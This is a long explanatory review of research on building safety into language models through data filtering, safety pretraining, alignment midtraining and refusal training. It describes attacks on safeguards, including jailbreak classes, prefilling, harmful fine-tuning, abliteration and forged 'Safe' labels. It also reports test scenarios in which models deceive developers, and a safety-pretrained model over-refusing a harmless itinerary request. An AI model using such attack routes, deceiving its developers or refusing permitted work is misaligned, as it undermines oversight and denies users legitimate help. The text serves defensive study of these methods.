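A document filter has to keep or discard each document whole. Suppose an article about growing vegetables without soil mentions in one sentence that the method reduces the risk of *E. coli* and salmonella. Keeping the article teaches the model a little about disease, but discarding it also removes everything the article says about growing vegetables. Rathi and Radford (2026) avoided this choice in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing only the words about the dangerous subject from what the model learns. They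 used medicine as a stand-in for that subject and tried to preserve biology, the field closest to it.

Labelling is the hard part because nobody has marked up billions of tokens by hand. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They had language models describe the features and pick out the medical ones, and kept 600. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one of the features was active at all, and repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. The procedure can label the whole phrase "insert the catheter", where a keyword search would find only "catheter".

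Running this procedure on an entire training set would take far too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used it on a sample, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier reads text in both directions, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on what comes before and after it. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on test documents.

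During pretraining, the simplest way to use the labels is to leave medical tokens out of the loss. If $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, the model trains on

$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

In what Rathi and Radford call loss masking, the model still processes medical tokens as context for later ones but is not trained to predict them. A stricter version, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. This makes some sentences incoherent but eliminates one way the model could learn about medicine from context.

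Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with and without filtering out medical content. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. To predict medical text as well as their largest model with token removal, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, it would need about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one with token filtering wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, models trained with token filtering kept more of their biology knowledge than models trained with document filtering.

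Token removal also resisted fine-tuning best. Restoring medical performance in the largest model took 13 times as many tokens as in a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. With document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many. This is a much smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* reported, although the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and post-training methods.

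When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a few extra errors made the filter noticeably less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to remove more text, and a large enough model will still learn most harmless subjects from what remains. However, the aggressive filters did make the models somewhat worse at everything. Classifiers trained on less precise labels, which covered whole sentences or documents, learned to pick out individual tokens almost as well as those trained on token labels. A larger token classifier trained on a weak classifier's labels outperformed the weak one, whereas a larger document classifier did worse than the one that had labelled its training data. These results are encouraging for subjects such as weapons, where good labels are harder to get than in medicine.

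It is unknown whether the trend continues. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses, and no one has published a comparable test on a model close to the size of today's leading ones.

### Biological models that regained what they had lost

Some models train on DNA or protein sequences instead of prose. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations or design new sequences, and a malicious user might apply the same abilities to a virus. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. To reduce this risk, Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes animals, plants and fungi.

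Researchers usually test such models by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per letter. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of about 4.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that harm people. Its median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on these genomes, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 genomes it had not seen. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73 on the same 12 genomes, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade the immune system. It scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance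 and 1 is perfect. An existing specialised tool scores 0.8, so that tool would be more useful to an attacker for this task.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che et al., 2025) found faster recovery in the same model with its BioRiskEval tests. The researchers fine-tuned the model on most species in a genus (a group of closely related viruses) and tested it on a species they had held back. Within 50 steps, which took 43 minutes on one processor, the model predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. Recovery was much weaker when they held back a whole genus, so that the test viruses were more distantly related to the ones used for fine-tuning. Perplexity fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps in one virus family and did not change significantly after 2,000 steps in another.

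They also compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. The average rank correlation, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for a perfect ranking, rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours of processor time. The final score was close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

Wei and colleagues also tested Evo 2 without changing it, by training a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from a model's activations. They fitted the probe to laboratory measurements of 5,600 mutations and tested it on about 148,500 others. It did about as well with Evo 2's activations as with those of a model trained on unfiltered data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* presents this as dangerous knowledge that persists in the model. Evo 2 may instead have learned general rules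 from other organisms about how mutations affect proteins, and the probe may have learned from the laboratory data how to apply them to viruses. Under either explanation, the filter did not remove the ability, although an attacker would need similar measurements to use it.

Neither team could compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered version of itself, so they couldn't say how much capability the filter had removed or how much of it came back. The UK AI Security Institute and academic collaborators made this kind of comparison in October 2026. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained ESM-2-type models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data without viral proteins.

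Filtering viral proteins out of the training data worked, and it worked better on larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation between the models' predictions and laboratory results on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter and by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the correlation rose almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. The filter's effect varied a lot between viruses. At the largest size, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for more than three quarters of the loss in sequence prediction, and the filter hardly affected predictions about mutations in some other families.

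Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. At the researchers' prices, this cost roughly $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, $14 for one with 650 million and $47 to $79 for one with 3 billion. It also made the models very slightly worse on non-viral proteins. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

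### Why the results differ

O'Brien and colleagues called their filter resistant to tampering, and Maiwald and colleagues called theirs easy to undo. The amounts of computation involved are surprisingly similar. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so each full attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about

$$6 \times (6.9\times10^{9}) \times (3.05\times10^{8}) \approx 1.3\times10^{19}$$

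operations. Restoring the largest protein model took between $1.4\times10^{19}$ and $2.4\times10^{19}$. By this measure, the protein filter was no weaker.

The two teams mainly judged filtering by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with post-training safeguards, which fail after a tiny amount of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues considered an attacker's budget, and estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede much of this, writing that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not a large amount in absolute terms and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

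They expect data to be the harder thing to get. Creating the WMDP questions and training texts cost more than $200,000, and writing texts about real weapons might require rarer expertise. Viral sequences are mostly in public databases, already in the form a sequence model needs. This is probably the most important difference between the two kinds of model. But nobody has measured how good an attacker's text would have to be, and a rough collection of scientific papers might be enough.

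The tests differ too. A sequence model that learns one virus's genome has also learned much of its close relatives' genomes, because related viruses share long stretches of genetic sequence. Biological facts written in prose overlap less, so a model that learns how one virus spreads does not also learn how to grow another. If this explanation is right, sequence models should recover quickly on near relatives and slowly on distant ones, which is what Wei and colleagues found.

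For biological models, the results suggest controlling the data as well as the model. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some viral families had little effect on the models' ability to predict others, so a model apparently needs data from a family to predict it well. Restricting access to new and especially dangerous sequences could therefore make fine-tuning harder, although sequences that are already public would remain available. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering as a way to slow or deter attackers, not block them. Fine-tuning a biological model has historically taken time and skill, the paper notes, but coding agents can increasingly supply the skill.

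None of these studies measured whether a model could help someone cause harm. A filtered model may still be useful to an attacker even if it fails a quiz, and recovering a correlation of 0.164 may not give an attacker any practical help.

### What legitimate users lose

People who study dangerous subjects for good reasons have the most to lose from filtering. The knowledge that could help someone make a virus more dangerous also helps a vaccine designer or a doctor. Black and colleagues want better safeguards but warn that limiting what models can do with viruses may hinder vaccine design, especially in an epidemic, when speed matters most.

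Supporters of filtering reply that the measured losses are small. O'Brien and colleagues saw none on their general tests, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss, and Maiwald and colleagues found almost no change on non-viral proteins. But these tests mostly cover subjects at some distance from the one being filtered. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of collateral loss because both overlap too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. That is a sensible way to check whether the filter affected other subjects, but the study provides no estimate of what a virologist would lose. Rathi and Radford did test the neighbouring subject, biology, and found that their token filters slightly lowered scores.

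Another worry is that dropping 8% to 9% of all documents to eliminate a narrow part of biology must discard a lot of harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. They regard it as an engineering problem that better classifiers will solve, and their weak filter supports this view, since it removed about half as much text in the finishing stage.

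Removing dangerous knowledge could also make a model harder to control, since a model may need to understand a dangerous request to refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is enough for refusing all medical questions, but filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer would have trouble allowing questions about neurology while refusing those about infectious disease.

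A developer that keeps its weights closed could offer two versions, a filtered model for the public and a complete one for researchers whose identity it has checked. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement that makes use of filtering's main weakness, which is that filtered models can still use information in a prompt. The developer could connect the public model to a restricted library only when a trusted user is asking. Rathi and Radford propose training the missing material back into a copy of the filtered model, which they expect to be fairly cheap for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. The protein results cast doubt on whether it would be expensive for an attacker, at least for small models whose weights are public.

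## Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a second model to score training text by how well it matched human preferences, then trained a language model to predict text given its score. Their best models produced undesirable content up to ten times less often than models trained the usual way.

Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining means including harmful material in the training data, with some indication of how to treat it. Filtering is instead meant to keep the model from learning about a subject.

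### The four steps of Safety Pretraining

Maini and colleagues scored web text for harm, rewrote the milder cases, turned the worst into refusals and tagged harmful text with a warning.

A language model first scored a sample of web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5, giving a reason for each score. Two classifiers that needed less compute then scored the whole collection, and each text received the higher of their two scores. Using the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Some candidate scorers were far too sensitive. One gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing "potential radiation exposure".

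Next, a language model rewrote texts that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context about the harm. The rewritten texts took formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. For example, a web page showing a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. This step produced about 100 billion tokens.

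The researchers turned texts that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. They varied the speakers' names and occupations. They also had a model turn the dialogues into articles with the same moral lesson, which they call moral education.

In the last step, a program inserted copies of a special warning tag, amounting to 5% of the text's length, at random positions in harmful text, and never in harmless text. The model therefore learned to predict the tag near harmful content. A generation method called SafeBeam uses these predictions. It keeps several possible continuations of an answer, computes the probability that the tag would come next in each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. It then keeps the most likely of the rest and repeats the process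 for the next token.

The table shows an invented web page at each of the four steps. The page is a forum thread in which one person jokes about selling a stranger a fake concert ticket and another explains how to forge one. The example assumes that the classifiers score the two posts separately.

| Step | The joke | The forging instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 |
| Rewrite | Becomes a classroom talk about ticket fraud and what the buyer lost | Not used |
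| Refuse | Not used | Become a dialogue in which a teacher declines to help a student forge a ticket, then an article on why forgery is wrong |
| Tag | Warning tags at random points | Warning tags at random points |

Suppose a user asks the finished model how to forge a ticket. SafeBeam has four possible openings, with tag probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.01. It drops the first two, which probably lead towards instructions, and continues from the others.

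### What the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% measures

Maini and colleagues tested the recipe on models with 1.7 billion parameters, which they pretrained on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. Immediately after pretraining, harmful requests reworded as text to complete had an attack success rate of 44% on the standard model and 11% on the safety-pretrained one. The researchers then gave all the models similar post-training, including refusal training, which brought every model's attack success rate close to zero.

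The difference reappeared after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a harmless set of school mathematics problems. The standard model's attack success rate rose to 38.8%, while the safety-pretrained model's was 8.4%. The test requests came from the public collections HarmBench, TDC, JailbreakBench and AdvBench. They were plainly worded, and nobody searched for a jailbreak. The result is therefore good evidence that the safety-pretrained model's refusals survived one kind of harmless fine-tuning, but it provides hardly any evidence about jailbreaks.

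Maini and colleagues also added the ingredients one at a time:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | About 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model worse, perhaps because it never saw harmful material and so could not learn how to respond to it. The best evidence for teaching safe behaviour during pretraining comes from the tags. When the researchers introduced them only in post-training, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on mathematics.

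The data changes had almost no effect on general ability. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% with unaltered text and 42.9% with the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Wrongful refusals also did not increase on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

An outside test in *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable. It compared the published model with a standard model of the same size that Li and colleagues had trained. The safety-pretrained model answered 89% of ordinary requests helpfully, against 94% for the standard one, and scored about half as well on an instruction-following test. It refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, partly on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. The two models had different post-training, so pretraining may not have caused these differences. After Li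 and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-pretrained model on harmful examples, its attack success rate exceeded 75%, or 60% with SafeBeam.

### Which ingredients survive an attack on the model's internals

Someone with a model's weights can also suppress refusals without fine-tuning, by removing the activation pattern that accompanies them. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, did this to six versions of Maini and colleagues' model, each trained with different ingredients, and to four other open-weight models. They gave every model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the change.

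Before a pattern was removed from its activations, the version trained on rewritten text without refusal dialogues or tags refused more harmful prompts than any other version. Afterward, it stopped refusing many of them. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues reduced this loss, and the version trained with the full recipe lost the fewest refusals. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining these training methods spreads the signs of harm across many parts of a model's activations, so removing one pattern does less damage.

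This is plausible, but the experiment was small. With 50 prompts, a measured refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the data can't reliably rank versions that performed similarly. The grader checked only whether a model refused, not whether its answers were harmful. The attack was also the same for every model. It had no effect on Qwen3, although Konig and colleagues had disabled most refusals in an earlier Qwen model with a similar change. A model may therefore have kept refusing because the standard procedure found the wrong pattern, and an attacker who adapted the procedure to that model might succeed.

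### How early to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten, refusal and tagged material to three of the models after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, using only safe text before that point, and trained the fourth on only safe text throughout. Safety training that starts late might be superficial and easy to undo, but starting very early might interfere with learning the language itself.

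The best starting point depended on how the finished model generated text and what the researchers tested:

| Test | Best start with ordinary generation | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| The same requests after mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Requests with added text from an automated jailbreak search | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

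SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to predict the warning tag, so it makes sense that more practice with tags would help. But this doesn't explain why starting later worked better against the automated search. Sam and colleagues offer several hypotheses about timing but don't identify the mechanism.

An earlier start also means more safety data in total, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate. Sam and colleagues reply that the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. That is reasonable, although chance differences between training runs could also produce this result. Starting early did not appear to harm general ability. The average test score was 37.2% for the model that started at 0% and 36.1% for the one that saw only safe text.

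### Teaching the model to check its own writing

A model may be able to work out harmful answers from harmless facts. Li and colleagues showed this using invented drugs and effects. They classed a statement that a drug causes heart failure as a useful warning, but classed telling someone which drug to use to cause heart failure as harmful. They then removed all the harmful texts from a small model's training data and kept the warnings. The model still answered 30.6% of the harmful questions when an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, presumably because it could use the facts in reverse. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated the problem, but reduced accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

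Their alternative is to train the model to label its own writing as safe or unsafe at regular intervals. Before pretraining, a program splits each document into segments of up to 100 words, and a small classifier labels each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe", adding a category if it is unsafe. The program inserts the label after the segment. After the forging instructions in the forum thread, for example, it might insert "Unsafe: Non-violent Illegal Acts". A marker that ends the text follows each unsafe label. The model learns to predict these labels and markers along with the rest of the text, so when it later writes something harmful, it should label it unsafe and stop. The researchers also add these labels, which they call safety reflections, to the answers used in post-training.

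Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and tried two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker wrote the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue. In the other, an automated search looked for text that would make the model comply when added to a request. The figures are the shares of answers that a grader model judged to comply:

| Where the researchers added reflections | Attacker starts the answer | Automated search, DirectHarm4 requests | Automated search, AdvBench requests |
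|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Reflections in pretraining were useless unless post-training also included them. Post-training alone achieved most of the improvement. Against attackers who started the answer, its share was

$$\frac{64.2-17.7}{64.2-7.5} \approx 82\%.$$

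Pretraining accounted for the remaining difference, partly because it taught the model to recognise more harmful text. The model caught 91% of unsafe answers, up from 80%, though the share of its "Unsafe" verdicts that were correct fell from 98% to 95%. The full method caused little loss on general tests, and the model answered 96% of ordinary requests helpfully.

Pretraining also helped against fine-tuning on harmful examples, which quickly erased reflections that a model had learned only in post-training. But this result assumes that the developer runs the fine-tuning service, because it relied on two precautions that someone who downloads the weights could leave out. In the experiment, the developer mixed about 30 of its own training examples into the customer's data and started every answer with the marker that opens a verdict. With these precautions, the attack success rate was 0% after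 mathematics fine-tuning and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples, compared with 20.75% and 79.5% without them.

An adaptive attacker would probably target the verdicts. In the artificial world, starting the answer with a forged "Safe" label worked 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.6% for an ordinary word. That rate is still low, but the main experiment did not include a comparable attack on the larger models. The model can also write up to 100 words before it judges them, so a developer would have to hold back each segment until the verdict arrived, or the user might see harmful text before the model stopped. Longer intervals between verdicts weakened the defence in a smaller model, where attackers who wrote the start of the answer succeeded 21% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 33% with one every 1,000.

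### Adding examples of well-behaved AI

Web text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text leads models to behave the same way, and whether examples of good behaviour help. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. About 1% of one model's training data consisted of synthetic news articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well.

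The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving the developer. For example, a model designing its successor had to choose between making it faithful to the developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to the model's own. On questions with scenarios similar to those in the synthetic documents, the added examples reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The stronger evidence is that the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on 1,503 questions for which the team had written no documents. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data reduced the rates less, to 31% and 22% respectively.

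The advantage persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model. Its average score on general tests was about 4 percentage points lower.

The test questions are mostly about what an AI would do when its own interests conflict with its developers', and the model only has to choose between two written options. A model could do well on this test and still help a criminal, for example by explaining how to write malware.

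Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in the final 1% of base-model training. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. A developer could therefore try the method on a base model it already has. Researchers often call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), the added documents discuss the developer's specification for the model. Two models given the same fine-tuning afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described.

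*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) summarises conflicting results from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on documents about the principles written for it improved its behaviour as an agent in unfamiliar tests, and that the effect could persist through reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

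Baines and colleagues ran their own experiments on models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and trained a model on documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter that does not take price into account. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed it 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples used the cheaper crew instead of the one the charter required.

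The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation, so a developer who only asked it about its rules would not have noticed the change. The experiment used one artificial task, mostly one training run per setting, and no harmful requests. Even so, it suggests that a few badly labelled examples in post-training could undo the effects of much more extensive earlier training.

### What to check before paying for it

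*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that scoring the training data takes little computation compared with pretraining. However, every change to the recipe may require another pretraining run. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours of processor time, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour, for a model far smaller than today's leading ones. They could not afford to repeat runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. None of these studies pretrained a model with more than 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, so there is little direct evidence about whether the benefits hold for models as large as those in leading products.

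A developer should therefore start by adding the same material in post-training or at the very end of pretraining, which takes less compute than a new pretraining run. If that achieves most of the benefit, as post-training did for safety reflections, a new run is worthwhile only if the remaining benefit justifies it. The developer should compare models after all the post-training the product will receive, including reinforcement learning, and after the kinds of fine-tuning its customers are likely to do. Maini and colleagues' models differed right after pretraining, looked equally safe after refusal training and differed again after fine-tuning on mathematics. A developer who tested only after refusal training would have missed the benefit.

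The tests also need adaptive attacks, since most published results come from plain requests or standard attacks that did not target the particular defence. To measure false positives, the developer needs ordinary requests as well as harmless ones about sensitive subjects, because a test limited to sensitive subjects would not have included the itinerary for Japan.

If the recipe includes warning tags, developers have to choose the generation method before training. According to Li and colleagues, the tags are much less effective without SafeBeam. Sam and colleagues ran SafeBeam with ten candidate continuations, which takes considerably more computation per answer than writing one. A developer who can't afford that for every user should probably spend the money on the other parts of the recipe.

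## Training a model to refuse and to reason about the policy

Early refusal training taught models which requests to refuse. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly trained models to reason about the policy before answering.

### Examples, then rewards

Refusal training, like the rest of post-training, usually starts with examples of good answers. The examples pair forbidden requests with polite refusals and permitted requests with useful answers.

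The next step uses comparisons. For each request, a person or a grader model picks the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A cheaper method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without the reward model. Let $r$ be a refusal, $h$ a harmful answer to the same request $x$, $p$ the model in training and $p_0$ a fixed copy from before this step. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, give the DPO loss, which in this notation is

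$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(r\mid x)}{p_0(r\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(h\mid x)}{p_0(h\mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the preference counts. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the loss with $\beta = 1$ falls to $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.223$.

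### Two reasons refusals fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for why this training fails and designed jailbreaks to test them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can make these goals conflict. For example, one class of attack adds harmless-looking style rules that make an ordinary refusal hard to write. It worked on GPT-4 for 25% of the test requests but never worked when the researchers reversed the rules, which suggests that the rules caused the failures. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model would have the same problem, because the training objective trades safety against the other goals. InstructGPT's objective, for instance, penalized the model for moving too far from its base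 model.

The second explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more languages, formats and codes than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to encoded requests. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them and GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 3%, mostly because the weaker model couldn't read them.

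The main test used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and on every model, at least one of 28 attacks worked for each request. On 317 other requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. The researchers counted any answer on the subject as a success, however poor. The models are now very old, and the explanations have held up better than the figures. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses the second explanation to show why a model may resist several disguises separately but fail when an attacker combines them.

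### Refusals only a few tokens deep

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $h_1$ is the first token of a harmful answer and $h_{>1}$ is the rest,

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can make the product tiny by lowering only the first factor. If it lowers that factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the model will almost never give the harmful answer on its own, but an attacker who can supply the first token will get the rest 90% of the time.

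*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. When given the 330 harmful requests in the public HEx-PHI set, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had apparently learned from ordinary text that refusals usually continue as refusals. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was also small after the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

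Standard training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write training examples don't begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model soon stops producing harmful openings, so it is rarely penalized for what it would write after one.

This also explains why fine-tuning attacks work so fast. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks on Llama from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the early tokens of its responses changed most.

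Qi and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training on recoveries from a bad start. They assembled 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained to refuse immediately. The rest of the time, a program inserted the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, with $k$ chosen at random from 1 to 100, and the model trained to refuse from there. An example about forging concert tickets might read "First, find paper of the same weight I cannot help with this." To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it to repeat its original answers $y'$ to ordinary requests $x'$. The full loss is

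$$L = -0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y' \mid x')\big].$$

| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker supplies 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for text to add, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automated search, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
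| Repeated sampling with altered settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The defence did best against supplied openings, which the training examples imitate. All the openings in the test were shorter than the longest ones in training, so the results don't show how the model handles openings several paragraphs long. The automated search still worked on nearly a fifth of requests. In a general test of usefulness, graders preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. This is a small loss, although a preference score doesn't show how many harmless requests the model refused.

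Fine-tuning on harmful examples still made the improved model comply with harmful requests. A company that sells fine-tuning can also protect against this by limiting how much customers' data changes the first five tokens of the model's responses. This cut the success rate of one such attack on the original Llama model from 88.9% to 4.6%, but it lowered accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%.

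Other methods aim to spread refusal across more of the model. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations during training, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually switch off the neurons that refusal most depends on, so that other neurons have to take over. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method keeps the decision whether to refuse near the start of the response but has the model write an assessment of the request first.

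### Teaching the policy itself

A model that learns from labelled examples has to infer the rules behind the labels. It also has to start its answer immediately, before it has worked out what an unusual request is asking. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that addresses both problems in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, including o1 and o3:

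1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give the model a request together with the relevant part of the policy, and have it reason about the policy and answer.
3. Use a judge model that can see the policy to discard poor responses.
4. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers that remain. It now has to recall the rules from memory.
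5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model that can see the policy scores the model's answers.

The procedure needs no human-written answers. Earlier methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI also started from written principles but used them only to label training data, so the model never received the text of the principles.

If the method works as intended, it should reduce mismatched generalization, because the model can apply its general abilities to an unfamiliar request before deciding whether to answer. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for help with hiding payments from the police. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, using the same skill that made GPT-4 vulnerable to encoded requests. It then recognises the trick, checks the policy and refuses.

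OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT test than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests from XSTest, a set of prompts that often sound dangerous. But o1 also reasoned better than the other models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from teaching it the policy.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

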